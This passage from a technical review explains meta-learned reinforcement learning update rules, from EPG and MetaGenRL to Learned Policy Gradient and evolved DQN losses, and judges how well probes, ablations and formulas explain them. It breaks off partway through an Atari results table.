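# Interpreting meta-learned reinforcement learning update rules and discovered loss functions

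## Background: learned update rules and what explaining one involves

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a neural network, learns from rewards which actions to take. An update rule is the procedure that changes the agent's parameters based on its experience. For most of the field's history, people wrote update rules by hand, using derivations, intuition and trial and error. Since the late 2010s, several groups have instead used computers to search for them, with gradient descent, simulated evolution and, more recently, language models. Some of the rules found this way train agents better than standard hand-written ones. But a search produces only a rule and a score, without explaining why the rule works. If the rule is a neural network with thousands of parameters, even the people who ran the search may not understand why it works.

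### One learning step in numbers

At each time step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a according to its policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in that state. The environment then returns a reward R and a new state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. In practice most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. The sum of the discounted rewards is called the discounted return.

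The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

The agent has to estimate V from experience. It could wait until the episode ends and use the return it actually collected, but that is slow, and a single return is noisy. Temporal-difference learning uses the next estimate instead. Suppose V(s) = 0.5, and the agent acts, receives a reward of 0 and lands in a state s′ with V(s′) = 1.0. The target for V(s) is then

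R + γV(s′) = 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9,

and the error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 0.54. No reward has arrived yet; V(s) rose only because the estimate for the next state was high. Building a target partly from later predictions in this way is bootstrapping. Over many visits it carries the effect of a distant reward back, state by state, to the actions that led there.

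The same error of 0.4 can also improve the policy. R + γV(s′) is a one-sample estimate of Q(s, a), so the error estimates the advantage A of the action just taken. A policy-gradient step moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction A · ∇ log π(a|s), which makes the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the policy has two actions, each with probability 0.5, and one adjustable score per action, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The gradient of log π(a|s) is +0.5 with respect to the chosen action's score and −0.5 with respect to the other's. With a learning rate of 0.5, the chosen action's score rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, so the probability of the chosen action goes from 0.50 to about 0.55.

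Repeated steps of this kind push a policy towards certainty, sometimes before it has tried enough alternatives. Policy entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. It is 0.69 for an even split between two actions, 0.33 for a 90 to 10 split, and zero when one action is certain. Many methods add a small entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring.

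There are two ways to write such an update. One is to give a loss, here ½(0.9 − V(s))² with the 0.9 held constant, and gradient descent on that loss produces exactly the value step above. The other is to keep the squared loss fixed and give only the target, 0.9. A computer searching for an update rule can therefore learn either the whole loss or just the target. Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, pointed out that both forms can express a wide variety of algorithms. They suspected that learning a target is safer, because an update that always moves towards something is less likely to diverge immediately.

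### PPO's clipped objective

A batch of experience costs a lot to collect, so one would like to take several gradient steps on it. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that gathered the data. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the best-known remedy and the usual hand-written yardstick for learned rules. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, based it on the probability ratio r, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. In the example above r = 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1. For each sample PPO maximises

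min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip forces r into the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

Suppose an action has advantage A = 1 and ratio r = 1.5, with ε = 0.2. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, and PPO takes the smaller, 1.2. Raising r further doesn't change this value, so the sample contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1 instead, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is the unclipped −1.5. The sample still contributes a gradient, which lowers the probability of a bad action that the policy has made more likely. If the policy has instead halved the bad action's probability, the terms are −0.5 and −0.8, the minimum is the clipped −0.8, and the gradient is again zero. Clipping therefore ignores a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the unclipped objective.

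Clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio r but does not bound r itself, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses. Updates from other samples in the batch change the same network parameters and can push r well past 1.2.

Mathematically, the curve doesn't have to go flat at 1.2, or go flat at all, or treat good and bad actions alike. Schulman and his co-authors chose that shape because it was simple and worked, but a computer could search for another.

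### Learning the rule itself

Meta-learning, as used here, has two loops. In the inner loop, agents train under an update rule with adjustable numbers called meta-parameters, written η. In the outer loop, the search changes η according to how well those agents did, and more agents then train under the changed rule. The outer loop is the hard part, because the search must find which direction to move η when an agent's final return is the result of thousands of updates, each shaped a little by η.

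Meta-gradients obtain that direction by calculus. In the account of Xu and colleagues, one holds η fixed for M updates, which take the agent's parameters from θ to θ′, and then scores θ′ on fresh experience with an outer loss L. Each update is a differentiable function of η, so the whole sequence is too, and the chain rule gives

dL/dη = dL/dθ′ · dθ′/dη.

The meta-gradient in the value example can be computed by hand. With learning rate η, the new estimate is V′ = 0.5 + 0.4η, which is 0.54 at η = 0.1. If fresh experience from the same state then gives a return of 1.0, the outer loss ½(1.0 − V′)² has slope −0.46 in V′. V′ has slope 0.4 in η, so the meta-gradient is the product, −0.184. Because it is negative, a larger η would have lowered the outer loss, so the outer loop raises η. When the rule is a neural network, thousands of parameters take the place of η, but the meta-gradient is calculated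 the same way.

Differentiating through an agent's whole lifetime requires storing every intermediate step, and memory is limited. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) therefore differentiates through only a short sliding window of updates. This truncation biases the gradient, because it omits effects of η that appear after the window ends.

Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through training at all. They rest on an identity that Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, state for any smooth score F:

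∇ E[F(η + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[F(η + σε) · ε],

where the gradient is with respect to η, ε is random noise and σ sets its size. In words: perturb the meta-parameters at random, train agents under each perturbed rule, and move towards the perturbations that scored better. With a single meta-parameter, σ = 0.1 and the mirrored pair ε = +1 and ε = −1, suppose the agents end with returns of 12 and 10. The estimate is (12 − 10) / (2 × 0.1) = 10, so η should go up. The outer loop needs nothing but the two final returns. It pays for this in computation, since every score requires a complete training run.

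A learned update rule can take three forms. It can be a neural network, which can represent almost any function but which nobody can read. It can be a formula that evolution assembles from operations such as addition and maximum. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes these formulas as interpretable, unlike neural losses. Or it can be program code, as with DiscoPOP (2024), a loss for training language models on human preferences that was chosen from candidates written by a language model. People can read a formula or program line by line, but they must still work out why it is effective. For example, a student can know what every symbol in PPO's objective means without knowing why agents trained on it do well.

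### Four meanings of "we understand this rule"

Researchers who say that they understand a learned rule may be making any of four claims, and each has its own test.

Explaining a learned update rule may mean showing that a learned quantity corresponds to a known one. The test is a probe, a small model trained to predict the known quantity from the learned one and then tested on new cases. Oh and colleagues, for instance, let their update rule determine what a vector of 30 numbers should predict, then trained a small network to recover the true values of states from that vector.

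They may mean that the rule depends on the quantity. Testing this requires perturbing the quantity or removing it (an ablation) and checking whether agents still learn. A probe cannot test this because it leaves the quantity unchanged.

An explanation can also be a closed-form surrogate, a short formula that does the same job as the learned network. If agents learn as well under the formula as under the network, the formula has captured whatever mattered on the tasks tested. Lu and colleagues replaced a learned network with a two-line formula that matched the network's performance.

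Finally, a theorem may apply to the rule. Lu and colleagues searched only among drift functions, which are penalties on changing the policy that meet certain conditions. Any rule built on such a penalty provably does not lower the return at any step.

A probe can decode a concept from an agent's outputs even when that concept has no effect on how the policy learns. In an invented example, an agent has a policy and a second output y, computed by separate networks. The update rule moves y towards R + γy(s′), so y becomes a value function. The rule changes the policy in the direction G · ∇ log π(a|s), where G is the observed return. A probe would recover the value function from y perfectly, but the policy update doesn't depend on y, so the policy would learn exactly the same way if y were removed.

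With one term changed, the policy moves in the direction (G − y) · ∇ log π(a|s). Subtracting y makes individual steps less noisy without changing the average step. Removing y now slows learning, so the rule passes the ablation as well as the probe. These tests still don't identify the formula, because the same slowdown would appear whether the rule subtracted y, divided by it or used it as a threshold.

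A surrogate can match a learned network in every test and still differ from it on inputs the tests never reach. Suppose a network agrees with PPO's objective for every probability ratio below 2 but departs from it above that. If no agent in the tests reaches a ratio of 2, PPO will get the same scores as the network, and the difference will show up only on a task where larger policy steps take the ratio above 2.

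The theorem is the most general of the four but in one respect the least informative, because it cannot explain why one update rule outperforms another. Its conditions hold for PPO, for the rule that Lu and colleagues learned, and even for a penalty of zero everywhere. It also assumes that the agent maximises its objective exactly at each step, which in practice a few steps of gradient ascent only approximate.

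### Two early neural losses

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG; Houthooft et al., 2018) introduced one of the first learned losses for deep reinforcement learning, a neural network evolved to train simulated robots such as a hopper, a walker and an ant. The network took in the states, actions, end-of-episode flags and policy outputs from the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps, compressed them with convolutions over time, and output a single number for the agent to minimize. In four of the seven task families, the network received no rewards, and rewards entered only through the outer loop, which scored the finished agents. The outer loop used evolution strategies, which had no obvious alternative because the final return is not an explicit function of the loss parameters. It ran 256 workers on 64 perturbed versions of the loss for 5,000 rounds. For the first 500 rounds, an ordinary policy-gradient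 loss was mixed in with shrinking weight to get learning started.

The loss trained agents faster than PPO, and to higher returns, on the task families for which it had evolved. The comparison somewhat favours the loss, since the PPO baseline was only moderately tuned and PPO performs poorly with the small batches used in these experiments. The team had only indirect evidence of how the loss worked internally. The loss's gradients had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with PPO's, which the team interpreted as related but different. Its output was most sensitive to the current time step, though it responded to the whole buffer. It also tended to produce small policy changes with occasional sudden jumps. On a task where the robot must find out whether running forwards or backwards is rewarded, some of the jumps occurred as the robot turned round. The sensitivity measurement is the closest of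 these to an ablation, but it gives only the slope of the loss at one point and doesn't show how an agent would learn if the input were removed.

EPG's learned losses were also narrow in scope. A loss evolved on goals to a simulated ant's right could also train the ant to reach goals to its left. But Houthooft and colleagues thought the same loss was unlikely to be useful for a very different task such as the video game Space Invaders, whereas a hand-written loss can be used for both.

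Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, addressed that weakness with MetaGenRL. Their loss was a small recurrent network of about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for the agent's policy and value estimator combined. The network processed a stretch of experience backwards in time, so that later rewards could affect the loss for earlier actions. At each step it received the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time, and value estimates for the current and next states. They trained the loss with meta-gradients instead of evolution and, as a shortcut, replaced the return with a critic, a network that estimates Q. They used the loss to update the policy by one step, measured how the critic's estimate changed, and differentiated back through that step to the loss.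 Using more policy steps did not help, and performance fell with five.

This loss did work on a robot outside its training tasks. After meta-training on a lunar lander and a running cheetah, it trained new agents on the hopper to an average return of 2,363, compared with 1,894 for PPO and 8 for EPG. DDPG with later refinements reached 2,718; DDPG is the hand-written method that MetaGenRL builds on. On the cheetah, which was a training task, MetaGenRL reached 2,552 and DDPG 8,315.

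Kirsch and colleagues also ran ablations, meta-training a new loss for each reduced set of inputs. Losses trained without the time input still worked well. Agents made no meaningful progress without any value estimates, but without the next state's estimate alone, V(s′), they did no worse, and in some runs better. These results show which inputs a good loss of this kind can do without. They don't establish that a particular finished loss relies on V(s) and not on bootstrapping from V(s′). Testing that would require removing an input from the finished loss and leaving the rest of it unchanged. In a footnote, Kirsch and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the loss contains any technique for reducing bias or variance, particularly as it is unlikely to have rediscovered a known one. In their conclusion, they call for "introspection methods".

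Lu and colleagues observed in 2022 that neither EPG nor MetaGenRL had led to a new algorithm that anyone could write down, perhaps because the learned losses were hard to interpret. The architectures support this explanation to some extent. A function of a thousand steps of a robot's history has no graph that a person could look at and imitate, and Lu and colleagues limited their own learned network to two basic quantities, the probability ratio and the advantage, partly because more would have made it harder to analyse. There was also less to gain from finding a formula, since one for EPG's loss would have served only a small family of tasks, and one for MetaGenRL's would have described something weaker than DDPG on most of the tests.

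## Learned Policy Gradient (2020): a network that invents its own predictions

MetaGenRL's loss relied on value estimates from a critic that Kirsch and colleagues trained with a standard hand-written rule, and agents made no progress without those estimates. In 2020, Oh and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether a search could find both what an agent should predict and how to use the prediction, without such a critic. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), trains agents that output a policy and a vector of 30 numbers whose meaning is not fixed by the agent's design. The team therefore had to run experiments to find out what the agents were learning to predict. The predictions turned out to be close to a value function, though how close, and how much of it the rule uses, is less settled than the headline result suggests.

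### The agent and the rule

For each state s, the agent outputs its policy π(a|s) and the prediction vector y(s). A softmax makes y a probability distribution over 30 categories. Oh and colleagues took this form partly from distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the whole distribution of its returns rather than just their mean. In LPG, however, nobody assigns the categories to returns or to anything else.

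The update rule is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory from one step to the next. The agent acts for 20 steps, and the LSTM then processes those steps in reverse order. At each step it receives the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount γ, the probability π(a|s) of the action the agent took, and the prediction vectors y(s) and y(s′) of the current and next states. It outputs a number π̂, the policy adjustment, and a vector ŷ, the target for y(s). Because the order is reversed, both outputs can depend on anything that happened later in the 20 steps.

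The agent's parameters θ then move in the direction

Δθ ∝ E[ π̂ · ∇ log π(a|s) − α_y · ∇ D_KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ) ].

The first term is a policy-gradient step with π̂ in place of the advantage. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL = Σ yᵢ log(yᵢ/ŷᵢ), which measures how far the distribution y is from its target ŷ and is zero only when the two are equal. Lowering this divergence moves y towards ŷ, and the coefficient α_y sets how strongly.

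Temporal-difference learning is a special case of this form. Suppose y has only two entries, (v, 1 − v), where v is the estimated value of the state. If v = 0.5, the next-state value is 1.0, the reward is 0 and γ = 0.9, the LSTM can output the usual bootstrapped target, ŷ = (0.9, 0.1), and the usual advantage, π̂ = 0.4. With a learning rate of 1 and α_y = 0.5, one step on the two scores behind the softmax moves y from (0.50, 0.50) to about (0.63, 0.37). With other weights, the LSTM could ignore y and output the sum of the remaining rewards as π̂. The outer loop selects between these two rules.

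Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* that LPG can represent one hand-written method, A2C, but not another, PPO. A2C, or advantage actor-critic, is a standard method that combines a policy-gradient step with a bootstrapped value function. LPG lacks PPO's repeated passes over small batches, and it cannot clip the probability ratio because the LSTM receives only one probability per step.

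The LSTM receives no observations, and the only thing it receives about the action is how probable it was. Observations can take different forms in different environments, such as a cell number in a grid or a frame from a video game, and the set of actions may differ too. A network that took either as input would be tied to one kind of environment, as EPG's loss was. LPG's inputs exist in any environment where an agent chooses among discrete actions. Oh and colleagues add that leaving out the observations prevents overfitting, since the rule cannot memorise which states of a training task are good. Observations still affect the update indirectly, because the agent computes π and y from them.

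According to the supplement by Oh and colleagues, a small network φ with 16 hidden units compresses each 30-number prediction vector y to one number before it reaches the LSTM. The LSTM therefore receives six numbers per step, only two of which, φ(y(s)) and φ(y(s′)), come from the predictions.

### Fifteen toy tasks and a five-update window

The outer loop looks for the meta-parameters

η* = arg max_η E_environment E_θ₀ [ G ],

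where θ₀ is an agent's random starting point and G is its expected discounted return at the end of its lifetime, after it has made all N of its updates with the rule η. The meta-gradient is a policy gradient for the finished agent, ∇_η log π_θN(a|s) · G, taken with respect to η.

In practice the meta-gradient goes back through only five of the agent's updates. In the tabular grid worlds, a lifetime lasted 3 million steps and each update used 1,280 of them (20 from each of 64 parallel copies of the environment), so an agent made about 2,300 updates in a lifetime. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) call the truncated objective myopic.

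Oh and colleagues used fifteen training tasks. In ten of them, an agent moves around a small grid and collects objects worth +1 or −1, some of which may end the episode or reappear later. The objects' locations are fixed in five of these grid worlds and change every episode in the other five. The last five tasks are delayed chains, in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of the episode, up to 50 steps later. Two of the chains also give random rewards along the way that don't depend on the agent's actions.

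The tasks favored update rules that gave y a meaning. Most episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps, but the LSTM processes 20 steps at a time. On a 50-step chain, no stretch of 20 steps contains both the first action and the final reward, so a rule that ignored y could never credit that action with the reward. A rule can solve such a chain by making y(s) predict the coming reward and using y to adjust the policy.

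Finding such a rule is hard, because each half is worthless without the other. A good target ŷ changes nothing about the agent's behaviour until the LSTM also uses y to compute π̂, and using y is pointless while its contents are noise. The short window makes this worse, since the meta-gradient registers an improvement in y only if the policy benefits within five updates. Oh and colleagues found meta-training unstable and added four stabilising terms to the meta-gradient:

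E[ ∇ log π_θN(a|s) · G + β₀ ∇H(π_θN) + β₁ ∇H(y_θN) − β₂ ∇‖π̂‖² − β₃ ∇‖ŷ‖² ],

where H is entropy and all gradients are with respect to η. The entropy terms favour rules that keep the policy and the predictions from becoming too certain, and the squared terms favour rules that make small changes. None of the four appears in the agent's own update. They shape the rule during the search and then drop out.

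Training one rule on dissimilar tasks caused a further difficulty. The best size of π̂ is small in an environment where the learning rate is relatively high and large where it is relatively low, but the LSTM has no input that distinguishes the two cases. The team therefore used a bandit, a simple trial-and-error procedure, to choose the learning rate and α_y for each environment according to the final returns each choice had produced. The candidate learning rates ran from 20 to 80 for agents stored as tables and from 0.0005 to 0.01 for neural network agents. In a new environment, a person has to choose the learning rate and α_y, as with any hand-written algorithm.

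The search ran 960 lifetimes in parallel, for about ten billion steps in all, and took about 24 hours on a 16-core TPU. To reduce noise, the outer loop computed its meta-gradients with A2C, a human-designed algorithm that uses an ordinary value function. The LSTM had no access to that function, so the search had to discover what the prediction vector should contain, but A2C guided that search.

### What the thirty numbers contain

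Oh and colleagues studied y in three grid-world experiments. In each, they held the policy fixed while LPG updated only y. This imitates policy evaluation, learning the values of a fixed policy. It let them study the predictions without the policy changing at the same time, as it normally does in training.

For the first experiment, Oh and colleagues built a new grid world with two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a set of actions not used in LPG's training. They gave the agent a near-optimal policy, let LPG update y, and plotted each of the 30 numbers in y as a map of the grid. In some of the maps, values were high around the positive objects and decreased across neighbouring cells, much as the true values did. The team took this as a sign that LPG makes agents predict future rewards and bootstraps from those predictions.

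The first half of that reading is well founded, at least for some of the 30 numbers, but the maps are weak evidence for bootstrapping. The LSTM alone passes information about rewards back through 20 steps, and an agent can usually reach an object in fewer steps than that in grids as small as the training ones (the largest was 13 by 13). High values would therefore spread around the objects even if the rule never used y(s′).

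The value regression used measured errors instead of a visual comparison. The team generated prediction vectors in many grid worlds with the discount set to 0.995. For each of four discounts (0.995, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9), they trained a probe to predict a state's true value from the 30 numbers in its prediction vector, then measured the error on ten grid worlds not used to train it. For comparison, they trained a second probe on a single number, the value that TD(λ) had learned at a discount of 0.995. TD(λ) is a form of temporal-difference learning whose target is a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with less weight on those that look further ahead.

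At a discount of 0.995, the probe on y was almost as accurate as the one on the TD(λ) value. At lower discounts, the probe on y still recovered the true values, while the probe on the TD(λ) value did not. A single value cannot distinguish a small reward that comes soon from a large one that comes late. For example, at a discount of 0.995, an immediate reward of 0.61 and a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away are both worth about 0.61. At 0.9, the first is still worth 0.61 but the second is worth less than 0.0001, and a probe that receives only the number 0.61 cannot tell which applies. The prediction vector must therefore contain some information about when rewards arrive as well as how much they add up to.

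The regression is good evidence that y holds more information than a scalar value function, but the comparison favored LPG because y has 30 numbers and a scalar value function has one. An agent that learned four ordinary value functions, one for each discount, would pass the same test by construction. The regression doesn't establish whether y holds more information than 30 hand-designed predictions would.

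The probe result also doesn't show that the update rule uses the extra information. The probe took all 30 numbers in y as input, but the LSTM receives only φ(y), the single number that the small network computes from them. Any information in y about the timing of rewards can therefore influence the policy adjustment only through one number per state. Oh and colleagues don't report a probe trained on φ(y), which would have tested what information the rule receives.

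The LSTM's 20-step window may explain how y can hold so much information when so little of it passes through φ. At a discount of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away keeps only 12 per cent of its weight, so the LSTM can estimate short-range values well from the rewards it processes directly, with little bootstrapping. At 0.995, the same reward keeps 90 per cent. If rewards continue beyond the 20 steps, an accurate value at 0.995 has to include information about them, which probably enters through φ(y(s′)). If so, the result at the original discount is better evidence that LPG bootstraps than the other three, though it is the least surprising.

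To test whether LPG's predictions converge, Oh and colleagues started two agents with the same fixed policy but different random prediction vectors and let LPG update both vectors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the vectors, averaged over 128 grid worlds, fell almost to zero over about 200 iterations. Unlike temporal-difference learning, whose estimates are proven to converge to the expected return for tabular agents, LPG has no convergence proof. Its outer loop rewards only performance, so its predictions could in principle have cycled or diverged.

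This result matters for the other two experiments because if the final y depended on its random starting point, there would be no reason to expect a probe trained in one lifetime to work in the next. The convergence test indicates that y has a stable meaning for a given environment and policy. However, an average over 128 worlds can hide a few failures, and two vectors can stay close together while both keep moving. More importantly, the test doesn't cover normal training, in which each update changes the policy and therefore the true values.

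### Whether the learned predictions help

Oh and colleagues examined the role of y through a variant called LPG-V, which keeps the learned policy adjustment but replaces y with a value function trained by TD(λ). Like MetaGenRL's ablations, this variant came from a new search. They did not report an ablation of the finished rule, such as scrambling φ(y) and training new agents.

Across the fifteen training tasks, LPG did much better than LPG-V and beat A2C on most of them. LPG-V was not clearly better than A2C. The search for LPG-V was stable even without the stabilising terms, while the search for the full LPG was harder but produced a better rule. The team concluded that learning what to predict was the key to LPG's performance.

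Predictions can also help an agent when the policy and y share a neural network, because training the network to predict y may improve its internal features. The policy would then benefit even if the update rule never used y. This can't happen in nine of the fifteen tasks, where the agent was a table with separate entries for the policy and for y, so y could affect the policy only through φ and the LSTM. In the tasks with neural-network agents, y may help in both ways.

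In separate ablation runs, the team removed the softmax from y (and replaced the divergence with a squared distance), the entropy term for y, the squared penalties on π̂ and ŷ, and the bandit that balanced the hyperparameters. Each removal lowered the average return and tended to make meta-training very unstable, so the method needed all four parts. These results are little help in explaining how the finished rule works, because three of the four parts are used only during meta-training.

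A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Oh and colleagues doubted that LPG had discovered anything new. The reviewer argued that the inputs implicitly force y to be roughly a value function, because the LSTM gets a reward, a discount and one number for each of two successive states, the same quantities that temporal-difference learning uses. The reviewer also suspected that LPG-V did badly because the team had tuned it less carefully than LPG, although they had tried LPG-V both with and without the stabilising measures and kept the best version.

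A true value function satisfies that equation, V(s) = E[R + γV(s′)], and temporal-difference learning works towards it. The published paper contains no such comparison. The gap between LPG and LPG-V counts against the strongest version of the objection, since a plain value function should have performed equally well if y were nothing more than that. But the two positions are compatible, because φ(y) might effectively be a value that the learned target updates faster, or with less noise, than TD(λ) does.

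Oh and colleagues did not study the policy adjustment π̂ as closely as they studied y. Their supplement gives task definitions, hyperparameters and learning curves, but no plot or probe of how π̂ responds to rewards, the action's probability or the predictions, so it is unknown whether π̂ behaves like an advantage. The LSTM, with 256 units and six inputs, has roughly 270,000 weights, and they did not try to replace it with a formula.

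In 2024, Jackson and colleagues trained agents with a reimplementation of LPG for different lengths of time and found that policy entropy declined on the same schedule in every case. The rule has no input for how much training remains, so they built a version with one.

### From toy tasks to Atari

Oh and colleagues then used LPG, without further meta-training, to train agents on 57 Atari video games, a standard benchmark. These agents were convolutional networks that learned from screen images, although most of the meta-training tasks had involved only tables. They ended above human level on 14 games. LPG performed worse than A2C overall but better on a few games, such as Tutankham. It learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a mediocre policy in Yars' Revenge.

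This transfer was surprising for a rule trained on nothing more complex than small grids and chains, and it is the main reason to think that LPG contains something general. Two details qualify the result. The team chose the best version of the rule and its hyperparameters by performance on Breakout and Boxing, so two of the 57 games influenced the selection. They also added a hand-written method for reducing noise, which slightly improved the results: the agent trained a separate output f(s) to predict the policy adjustment π̂, and this prediction was subtracted from π̂ as a baseline.

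The number of games above human level grew as Oh and colleagues added training tasks, and the delayed chains helped especially. They inferred that both the number and the kind of training tasks matter. Jackson and colleagues objected in 2023 that the three sets of tasks differed in number and kind at once, so comparing them could not separate the two factors. Oh and colleagues also plotted the counts beside those of well-known hand-written algorithms, but warned that differences in preprocessing and network design rule out a strict comparison.

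They ran the missing controls on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and found better evidence for both claims than the original had. Training on more randomly drawn grid worlds gave better transfer. For the same number of worlds, the ones Oh and colleagues had designed by hand gave better transfer than random ones, and five of them outperformed 64 random worlds.

The same study then automated the choice of tasks. Its method, GROOVE, keeps LPG's architecture but trains it more often on grid worlds where an A2C agent ends with a higher return than an LPG agent. On Atari, GROOVE had the higher mean score on 39 games and standard LPG on 17, with one tie. Both scored below the best hand-written algorithms of the time. Since GROOVE improved on LPG with the same architecture, some of LPG's weakness on Atari came from its training tasks rather than from limits on what the network could represent.

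None of this work examined what y predicts in an Atari game. The probes and maps all come from grid worlds, where researchers can compute the true value of every state and 20 steps cover much of what an agent can do. In a game that lasts thousands of frames, with a neural network that has to generalise across images, the predictions could be less accurate, unstable, or about something else. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, DiscoRL, that outperforms LPG.

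## Evolved Q-learning losses (2021): short formulas with a known effect

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched only among formulas, which avoided the difficulty of interpreting a network like LPG's. The search could start from the loss of Q-learning, a standard hand-written method, and the best-known formula it found adds a single term to that loss. This formula is short enough to work out on paper what values it pushes an agent's estimates toward. Explaining why those estimates should improve the agent's performance is harder.

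### Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

Q-learning trains an estimate of Q(s, a) and has no separate policy. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random actions for exploration. When action a in state s brings reward R and a new state s′, the target is

Y = R + γ · max Q_targ(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and Y = R if the episode has ended. The loss is the squared Bellman error δ², with δ = Q(s, a) − Y. In the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network estimates Q. Q_targ is an older copy of that network, refreshed only at intervals so that the target doesn't move with every update.

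The maximum biases the target upward. Suppose s′ offers two actions, both worth exactly 0, and each estimate is off by an independent random amount, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is below 0 only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, and it averages 1/3. With R = 0 and γ = 0.9, the target for the previous state averages 0.3 instead of 0. For m such actions, the bias of the maximum is (m − 1)/(m + 1), as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, so ten actions give 0.82. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states.

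Double Q-learning chooses the best action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another. If the two sets have independent errors, the average in the example is 0, the correct value. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks as double DQN, in which the current network chooses the action and the older copy supplies the value. They found that DQN's estimates on six Atari games ended well above the returns its agents collected, and that in two games the scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN gave more accurate estimates and better scores on several games. They also pointed out that the harm comes from errors that differ between states and actions, because overestimating every value by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of actions.

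Double DQN only partly removes the bias, because the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two Q-functions that supply each other's targets. Their agents overestimated less than double DQN and outperformed it on 47 of 57 Atari games. The new method also made half as many network updates per step of experience, so the lower estimates may not be the only reason for the better scores.

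### Evolving a loss

Co-Reyes and colleagues represented a loss as a graph. Its inputs are the state, action, reward, next state and discount. The other nodes apply the agent's network or an operation such as addition, maximum or logarithm, and the last node outputs the loss. Every node has a data type, so the search cannot, for example, build a graph that takes the logarithm of an action. A graph could have up to 20 operations, and DQN's loss fits in seven nodes.

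The search kept a population of 300 losses. In each cycle it drew 25 of them at random, copied the best, replaced one node of the copy with a random operation, added the result to the population and discarded the oldest member. It scored each loss by training new agents with that loss and averaging their returns, rescaled for each environment, over the whole of training. Both faster learning and higher final returns therefore raised the score.

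Training agents takes a lot of compute, and most mutations are useless or change nothing. The search therefore ran each new loss on ten random inputs and, if the outputs matched those of an earlier loss, reused the earlier score. About 70 per cent of candidates were such duplicates. The search first tested the rest by training an agent on CartPole, an easy task of balancing a pole on a cart, and dropped about 40 per cent of them. One search evaluated about 20,000 programs in roughly 72 hours on 300 CPUs.

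The environments came from a pool of four classical control tasks, including CartPole and a lunar lander, and twelve small grid worlds from MiniGrid. In most of the grid worlds, the agent's only reward is 1 for completing a task, such as finding a key and opening a door. Each of the two searches that produced the published losses used three environments besides the hurdle, which left the others for testing.

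When the search started from random formulas and used CartPole and the lunar lander as training tasks, it found δ², the temporal-difference loss that DQN uses. With CartPole alone, it found the same formula without the discount γ. The search rediscovered only the loss. Co-Reyes and colleagues had already specified that agents act on the highest Q-value, store their experience for reuse and keep an older copy of the network, but they had not specified that the loss should subtract the target from the estimate or square the difference. Starting from DQN's loss instead gave 40 per cent higher final training performance on a set of five environments, and both published losses come from searches that started there.

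### Two losses and their test scores

The simpler of the two is DQNReg:

L = 0.1 · Q(s, a) + δ².

DQNClipped is longer. With M for the maximum of Q_targ(s′, a′), it is

L = max[ Q(s, a), δ² + Y ] + max[ δ, γM² ].

In both, training treats Y and M as constants, so only Q(s, a) carries a gradient. Suppose Q(s, a) = 0.7, R = 0, γ = 0.9 and Y = 0.5, which makes M about 0.56 and δ = 0.2. The first maximum is Q(s, a), because 0.7 is more than δ² + Y = 0.54. The second is γM² = 0.28, which has no gradient. The loss therefore has a slope of 1 with respect to Q(s, a), whereas δ² has a slope of only 0.4, so DQNClipped corrects this overestimate more strongly than DQN would.

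On the control and grid tasks, with ten training runs each, DQNReg matched or beat DQN and double DQN almost everywhere, including on environments outside its search. The gap was widest on a few unseen grid worlds where the other methods never obtained a reward. DQNClipped also outperformed both baselines. Co-Reyes and colleagues then trained DQNReg agents on four Atari games, although the search had used no image-based task:

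| Method | Asteroids | Bowling | Boxing | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,364.5 | 50.4 | 88.0 | 39,544 |
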